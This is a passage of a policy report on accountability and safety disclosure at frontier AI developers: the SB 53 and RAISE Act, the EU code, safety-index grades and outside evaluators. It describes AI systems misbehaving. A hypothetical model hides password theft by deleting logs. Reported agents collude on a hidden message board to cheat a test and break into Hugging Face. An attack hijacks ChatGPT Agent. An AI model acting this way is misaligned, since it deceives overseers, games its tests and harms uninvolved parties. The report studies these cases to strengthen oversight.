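Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that such a law could, among other things, require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. British banking law goes further. Since March 2016, banks have needed a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to certain senior jobs. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if they can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

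Regulators use these powers, though not often. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous whistleblowing letter. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

Suppose a frontier developer had to file similar statements. In one, it might name the executive who decides whether staff can use a new model internally before testing is complete, and state that only the chief executive can overrule her. If staff used the model early and something went wrong, the regulator would know whose decision to examine. New York's three contact people don't serve this purpose, because they only have to receive the state's inquiries.

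A problem with copying the British approach is that banks have had decades to learn what reasonable steps look like, but nobody can say with much confidence what a reasonable person would do about a model that might be deceiving its testers. Regulators might punish bad luck or accept paperwork as proof of care. Founders could also use the named manager as a scapegoat. Cedar's head of safety, for example, might be formally responsible for releases while the founder, who holds 38.5% of the votes, made clear that she should approve them. The statements would therefore have to cover both the manager and anyone who can overrule them.

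### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Ownership lists and statements of responsibility would not show outsiders what these people privately want. Much of the best evidence on that comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the two sides put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes into evidence, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

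In 2017, only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "What will take me to $1B?", as Atkins (2026) reports in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*. He also wrote that converting the organisation without Musk's knowledge would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He testified that he had meant it would be hard to look at himself in the mirror, but that the change would still have served OpenAI's mission.

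Brockman also disclosed for the first time that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of the company, too little to fall under New York's 5% rule. In 2017, Altman had given him a share of Altman's family office, then worth $10 million, and Musk's adviser warned at the time that this would make Brockman more loyal to Altman. Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company, while OpenAI was planning to buy a lot of its chips. He said he had told colleagues about this, but not Musk.

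The evidence about Musk was awkward too. In early 2018 he asked to run OpenAI, either by making it part of Tesla or by owning most of a new for-profit arm, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Brockman testified that Musk wanted to build artificial general intelligence secretly at Tesla because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies who also sat on OpenAI's board for a time, passed him information about OpenAI after he left. Musk also exchanged texts with Zuckerberg about buying OpenAI together.

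A diary is better evidence of someone's aims than a mission statement, since the writer usually has no audience to impress. But Musk's lawyers chose which lines to read out, and a man who wonders in his diary how to get rich may also care about his charity. Brockman gave his account of Musk's plans as a defendant whom Musk was trying to remove from his job. The financial interests are less ambiguous, and a fairly ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have revealed them years earlier.

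On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The court therefore never decided whether anyone had betrayed the nonprofit mission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, California law allows three years for claims about charitable trusts and two for unjust enrichment, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plans since at least 2017. Musk said he would appeal.

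The public learned a lot, but only because one of the world's richest men fell out with his co-founders and sued them. By then, nine years had passed since Brockman wrote those entries, and OpenAI had long been a business.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know these things much sooner. In a deposition for the same trial, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one person's account, but it concerns the kind of override outsiders would most like to know about, and they learned of it well over a year after she left the company.

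Staff have good reasons to keep quiet about such things. They can lose their jobs, and much of their wealth may be in the company's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the threat once it became public.

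California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety researcher in Murati's position would have a good chance of protection. An accountant who discovered that a hidden investor could veto releases would probably have to rely on older, more general employment laws.

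New York seems to have dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act. In January 2026 The National Law Review listed a ban on retaliation among the Act's provisions, but the replacement text has no section on employees. The state's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report violations or substantial dangers to public safety. But a founder's plan to take control of a company may be neither illegal nor an immediate danger, so an employee who revealed it could be taking a large risk.

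Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, or motivated by a grievance such as a missed promotion. That is a reason for them to go first to a regulator who can demand the documents, and it makes the other disclosures more valuable. If Murati's employer had filed a statement of who could exempt a model from safety review, a regulator could have checked her account quickly.

### The costs of naming people

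These disclosures would reduce some people's privacy. An engineer's investments and personal relationships are mostly nobody else's business, and good candidates might turn down a job that required them to publish both. But the case for publication is strong only for a few dozen owners, directors and senior executives at each developer, and people in such positions at listed companies already have to make some of these facts public. For other staff, it would be enough for the company to check for conflicts itself and show a regulator how it does so.

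Security is a more serious worry. A list of everyone who can copy a developer's weights would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe, threaten or hack. Outsiders can already find many of a developer's staff online, but they can't easily tell which thirty out of three thousand have that access. Developers should therefore never publish these names. They could publish the number of people and their roles, and keep the names in a register that inspectors read on the premises, so that no government office holds a copy that could be stolen.

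Rivals already seem able to poach each other's staff without disclosures, though companies may also fear that disclosures would make it easier. After eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging them to take secrets with them. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that a judge dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, finding that xAI had presented "routine" parts of hiring as something sinister. Publishing the names of directors and executives would hardly make poaching easier, but listing obscure specialists might, which is another reason to describe those specialists by role.

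### Character and institutions

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made the more radical proposal that researchers develop tests for narcissism, psychopathy and sadism that people can't cheat. Others could then use the tests to screen heads of government and chief executives. Althaus and Baumann point out that several dictators responsible for the worst atrocities of the twentieth century, including Hitler and Stalin, seem to have had such traits to a high degree. People with these traits often want power and can be good at getting it, and advanced technology could let them do far more lasting harm.

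It is plausible that a sadist in charge of a very powerful AI system would be a disaster. The difficulty is in finding the sadist. Ambitious people can lie on questionnaires, as Althaus and Baumann recognise, and even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 200 leaders in the industry are malevolent, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 8 malevolent people and 19 others, so

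P(malevolent | flagged) = 8 / (8 + 19) ≈ 30%.

A board might reasonably look more closely at someone with a 30% chance of being malevolent, but publishing the result would be cruel to the 19. Whoever ran the test would also gain a lot of power over who leads these companies, so a malevolent person would have good reason to want to run it.

Many people would say this attention to individuals is a mistake, because good institutions are supposed to work even when bad people run them. A founder's personality matters less at a company with an independent board and a safety team that can refuse a release. Institutions are also easier to inspect than minds, and they last longer than any one chief executive.

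This is mostly right, and it is why decision rights matter more than biographies. But the people inside an institution can weaken it, and at a young company they may have designed it themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, but when it did, staff and investors helped reverse the decision. The company also had a safety board, and if Murati is right, Altman tried to get a model past it by saying something false.

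A developer could record each time a senior person overrules or bypasses a safety review, including the person's name and reason, and send the record to its directors and a regulator. If the same executive appeared nine times in a year, the regulator would learn something about both the executive and the company without having to speculate about anyone's personality.

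## Disclosing safety practices: what the laws require and what they have produced

Regulators need to know how a developer handles dangerous models as well as who runs it. California, New York and the European Union take roughly the same approach. The developer writes its own safety framework and publishes at least some of it. When it releases a model, it reports how it assessed the model's risks. It also reports serious incidents to the government within a set time. If it breaks its own framework, the government can sue or fine it.

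### How California got its law

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics and policy experts how the state should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. It took no position on any bill, but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers to explain their own models, since developers know them best, and would make sure that others could check the explanations.

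They treated transparency as a means to accountability and warned that it was "often insufficient" unless someone could verify what companies disclosed. They also wanted most disclosures to be public, because journalists, academics and users often notice harms before an understaffed government does.

Their evidence that voluntary disclosure was failing came from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they made public. On average, the developers scored 47% for disclosing their models' risks, 31% for disclosing how they reduced those risks, and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. The developers submitted the reports used for scoring, so the low scores can't simply be the result of researchers overlooking a web page.

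Three weeks later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested covering companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It noted that its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the equivalents at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did much of this. The law would therefore have required little change from those companies, but it would have stopped them from withdrawing the documents later, when their models were more dangerous.

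Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It includes most of what Anthropic asked for, plus incident reporting, which the California Report had recommended but Anthropic had not listed among its core points. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

An earlier, tougher text of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legal database Counsel Stack still carries that text, and its *New York § 1422* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The legislature repealed that text in 2026 and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word.

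### The three sets of rules compared

The California figures come from the statute's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York figures come from two New York State Senate sources, the text of the Act and *Violations* (2026). The EU column follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code contains no fines, so the last entry in that column comes from the AI Act.

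| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
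| What is public | The framework; a transparency report on each new model | The same, but the framework must describe procedures "in detail" | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| What only the regulator gets | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The full framework, model reports and incident reports; the model's design on request |
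| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergency | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Redactions | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The same | To protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
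| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws give the public more information than the European rules do, but they give regulators less. European officials can read a developer's full framework and ask for a detailed description of its model. European citizens may get only a summary of the framework, and only if the developer judges that publishing one is necessary. In California, the public and the state read the same framework.

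The penalties differ even more. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which worried the independent experts who led the drafting of the code. They had assumed the rules would apply to five to fifteen companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the rules to the most capable models. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

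The California and New York laws exclude many harms that people already worry about because they concern catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to one person's death, a signatory of the EU code would have ten days to report it, but California's SB 53 would normally not require a developer to report it.

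### Breaking your own rules

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses what to say about each. For instance, it must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

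This gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose Alder, the developer that published nothing beyond its mission statement, writes in its framework that it will do "appropriate testing" before a release. Birch, the one with dated targets, promises an outside team at least six weeks to test each model. Both then release a model after two weeks of testing. Birch has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the attorney general could not easily prove a violation by Alder. Lawyers at both companies would presumably recommend vague wording like Alder's next time.

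A developer can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore drop the six-week rule, release the model the next day and publish its justification nearly a month later. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from abandoning its pledge to pause. At most, it would have required the company to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway.

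New York's wording is slightly stronger. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A court could rely on New York's wording to reject a framework like Alder's, but it could also decide that a long, detailed description of vague procedures was enough.

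In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

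OpenAI's public framework let the Midas Project, a small outside group, compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did, as the law's supporters had hoped. But the two disagreed about what OpenAI had meant by its own words, and the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide, because only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

Critics say disclosure proves little without minimum standards. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. New York's original ban on deploying unreasonably risky models would have set a vague minimum, but the legislature removed it.

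Anthropic defended flexibility by arguing that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be counterproductive. Its trouble with its own unclear thresholds supports this. But the argument applies mainly to tests of particular capabilities. A rule that outside testers must have a minimum number of weeks with a model, or that the developer can't pay them more for a favourable result, would go out of date much more slowly.

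Signatories to the EU code must define levels of risk, justify them, say which safeguards each level requires, and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level reached so far. They must also keep their frameworks state of the art. They still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but an official can at least ask why one company accepts so much more than another.

### Quarterly summaries of internal use

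A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new model available to others, so it could use a much stronger model internally for months without publishing anything about it. Both states therefore require large developers to send the government a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Such a summary might explain that thousands of copies of an unreleased model are writing code for the next one, that the company has tested whether they would sabotage it, and that a monitoring system reads their work. The laws do not prescribe this content. They require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made none might claim that it had nothing to send. This excuse is weakened by the requirement that the developer describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, and then follow that framework.

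A company could also train a model, rely on it heavily and replace it in the three months between summaries. In California, a developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to the change.

California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to a new office in the department that regulates banks and insurers. Both offices must limit which staff can read them. This secrecy is reasonable because a candid summary would show a thief which models are worth stealing and how the company monitors them. But it makes the summaries' value depend on whether the offices have staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

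The public will see very little of this material. California's yearly report must cover incidents but need not discuss internal use. New York's report may include anything its office considers relevant to safety. Both states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws, but New York's exemption seems to cite the wrong section. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) places the duty to send summaries in section 1422, but the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421. California's equivalent reference is correct, so New York probably copied the sentence and forgot to update the number. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist could test it.

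### An incident at Cedar

Cedar, the hypothetical developer with a powerful founder, has more than $500 million in revenue and uses its newest model to maintain the company's computer systems, including some in New York. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs of the model's actions. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, her team finds that the model has been deleting entries to hide that it copied passwords for the training cluster. Nobody had asked the model to do this or set up a test of whether it would.

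Nobody has been hurt, so Cedar has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

- someone gaining access to the weights without permission, or altering or stealing them, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

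Cedar's model clearly deceived its developer, but the company could still argue that a few stolen passwords did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The founder, who wants to release the model in April, is persuaded by this argument, but the head of safety is not.

In New York, the 72 hours start when Cedar determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Wednesday's discovery was enough, Cedar must report by 3 p.m. on Saturday, even if it sends the question to a committee that meets the following Tuesday.

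California gives Cedar 15 days after "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when it finds the facts or when it decides that they count as an incident. Counting from Wednesday, the deadline is 18 March. If the committee confirms the incident on Tuesday 9 March, Cedar might claim that it has until 24 March. By either date, it would already have told New York. If the passwords had also given the model control of something that could soon kill people, Cedar would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

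The states' reporting forms need to cover only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause, and what the company plans to do. It requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

After Cedar reports the incident, each state must review the report and may pass it to other agencies. Neither state's incident-reporting rules let the agency order Cedar to stop using the model. The public will probably first hear of the incident in 2028, when both states are due to publish reports that combine incidents and omit company names.

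If Cedar says nothing, it risks up to $1 million in each state. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fines are at most

0.2 × ($1 million + $1 million) = $400,000,

which may be less than Cedar pays one of its engineers. Bad publicity and the chance that an employee will report the incident are probably stronger deterrents. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million would have even less to fear, because it must report incidents too but the laws' civil penalties apply only to large developers.

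If instead a foreign intelligence service copied Cedar's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under either state's definition. A signatory of the EU code would have to report it within five days, because the code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is injured. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property, so a Cedar employee might have legal protection for reporting a theft that Cedar had no duty to report.

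In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The state definitions would not have covered these incidents unless they involved injuries, enormous damage or deception of Anthropic itself. The public learned about them because Anthropic chose to publish.

### Redactions and summaries

Developers may redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

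Some redaction is necessary, because a report on whether a model can help make a pathogen shouldn't list the steps the model got right. But a redacted report could read, "The model completed [redacted] of the ten stages, which is below our threshold of [redacted]." Readers couldn't tell from this whether the model fell just short of a sensible threshold or far short of an absurdly high one. The company could call both numbers trade secrets, and neither state requires anyone to compare the published version with the original.

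A large developer may not need to redact much, because for each new model it has to publish only "summaries" of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can shorten an awkward finding to half a sentence without redacting anything. If that half-sentence is materially misleading, the developer has broken the law, unless it acted in good faith and the wording was reasonable in the circumstances.

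A regulator that routinely received the unredacted documents could address much of this problem, because it would see whether the hidden passages contained dangerous details or merely embarrassing ones. The EU's AI Office receives the full versions, and New York's office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

### The burden of several laws

California's and New York's laws are so similar that companies' frequent objection to differing state rules, that they duplicate work, is so far a weak argument against these two. A developer that meets New York's deadline and level of detail will nearly always satisfy California too, and it can use the same framework and transparency report in both states. The basic report, which smaller frontier developers must also publish, lists items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and would fit on a page.

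California and New York can also accept reports made under a federal law or guidance document if its incident rules are roughly as strict as theirs or stricter, though New York would still require copies. California overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that its cities and counties adopted after the start of 2025.

The objection could become stronger if the state laws change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and Illinois has its own law. If the states' definitions diverge, a company may have to work out separately for each state whether a model is covered and whether an incident is serious enough to report. Even then, the largest costs would fall on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue,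 for which a few more lawyers are a minor expense.

### Grades for the published frameworks

The fullest recent comparison of companies' safety practices is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

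| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
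| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The frameworks column is most relevant to the new laws. Five of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks, and their grades ranged from B- to D. Z.ai and Alibaba had published none and received D-, only slightly below xAI. If the reviewers are right, a company can meet a duty to publish a framework and still be hardly better than one that has published nothing. Critics of disclosure without minimum standards would expect this result.

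The index criticizes the published frameworks for having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. It recommends, for example, that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. The demand for numerical thresholds is harder to judge, because a precise threshold is of little use if the test used to measure it is unreliable.

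The grades call for some caution. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Every company that answered the questionnaire ranked above every company that did not. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more good things to count. The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

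The index also can't show whether the laws work, because it stopped collecting evidence five months after SB 53 took effect, before New York's law had started and before the EU could fine anyone. The institute remarks that Europe leads in regulation while Mistral, Europe's top AI company, came last. That may reflect Mistral more than European law, which was not yet enforced with penalties. However, the five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the laws prompted them to write more down.

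### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

Defenders of these laws can accept much of this criticism, because they see disclosure as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules for a technology they don't understand, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence lawmakers will need to write better rules. Anthropic made much the same argument in 2025.

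The Carnegie authors know the law well, and some of them helped inspire it. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. Another author now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised them, has moved to OpenAI.

Their argument depends on the disclosures containing something that lawmakers don't already know. Disclosures about internal use probably do, since outsiders previously had little more than anecdotes. The case is much weaker for disclosures about incidents, because the state definitions don't cover stolen weights or most break-ins. The Carnegie report itself says that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. No reporting rule can make a company disclose a danger it hasn't noticed, and Bommasani and colleagues observed that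 developers don't fully understand their own models.

Officials must also be able to use the evidence in time. The California Report notes that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and it warns that society has only a fraction of that time to regulate AI. California's office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and New York's does not have to until 2028. If lawmakers wait for several of these summaries before acting, the models described in the early ones will be long out of date.

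New York may be able to move faster. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), its office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation if it decides that they would improve safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require reports of stolen weights and of break-ins that hurt nobody, without waiting for the legislature or for the first theft.

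## Letting outsiders check what developers say

A developer writes its own framework, system card and incident reports, and outsiders can check the claims in them in at least five ways. People tend to call all of these verification, but each needs different access and can establish different things.

### Five kinds of check

To test a finished model, an evaluator needs to run it, preferably before release and sometimes with its safeguards off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent into an attack that worked about half the time. A test like this can prove that a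 weakness exists but not that there are none, since CAISI would have missed this attack if it had stopped a little earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators can also confirm that a company's own tests measure what they are supposed to. Evaluators learn almost nothing from either kind of work about models the developer doesn't hand over.

To check compliance, an auditor needs records and interviews more than access to the model. Birch, the hypothetical developer that promised outside testers six weeks, would have contracts and access logs showing whether it gave them only two. But an auditor can only hold a developer to what the framework requires.

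A reviewer can also check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

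Investigating an incident requires logs, transcripts and conversations with the people who were there, and it can establish what happened and sometimes why. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log their models' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst cases in more depth to find out what "motives" drove the model and how its training produced them.

Finally, an evaluator can work inside the company, with standing access to its code, tools and staff. The evaluator can then see what the company does day to day, including how it trains models it may never release. But after sharing an office with the company's staff for a year, the evaluator may start to see things the company's way.

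### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

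In a 29 July update, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike, and that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood published a separate 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore heard first from the victim, then from the company responsible, and had no independent account for six weeks.

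*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is unusually frank about how its three investigators worked. They say they spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had cooperated through an improvised message board, largely to cheat on their test. They also found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

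OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. Each transcript records one agent's run, so these covered at most about 40% of the agents that joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, which it selected with a simple search for the board's address.

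They could then check for themselves how complete the data was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one among their transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. If 3% of the messages had come from agents missing from the data, the chance of a sample that contained none of them would be

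0.97^100 ≈ 0.048,

or about one in 20. The method also can't detect messages that someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, OpenAI says, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the board's software. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the record, but they couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and limited it to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also didn't examine OpenAI's internal inquiry or its planned fixes, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it has changed since.

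A lawsuit may reveal more than invited investigators can, because its parties can demand documents that investigators can only request. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Tests of finished models would not have covered about 95% of the attacking agents, which were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it never intended for production. An audit before 11 July might have caught the problem if OpenAI's framework had promised to isolate agents during internal tests and the auditor had happened to look at the right system. The best evidence for keeping evaluators inside the company continuously is in a footnote to the report, which says several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up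 unauthorised message boards since at least May. If the researchers had noticed by then, an evaluator working alongside them could have heard about it weeks before the attack.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The incident was one reason Anthropic's chief executive took up this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted them partly so that companies could trust each other's promises about the pace of development, but he committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not other companies did the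 same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too.

In negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

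Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, work laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove material in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers that it removed something and whether it thought the removal was justified.

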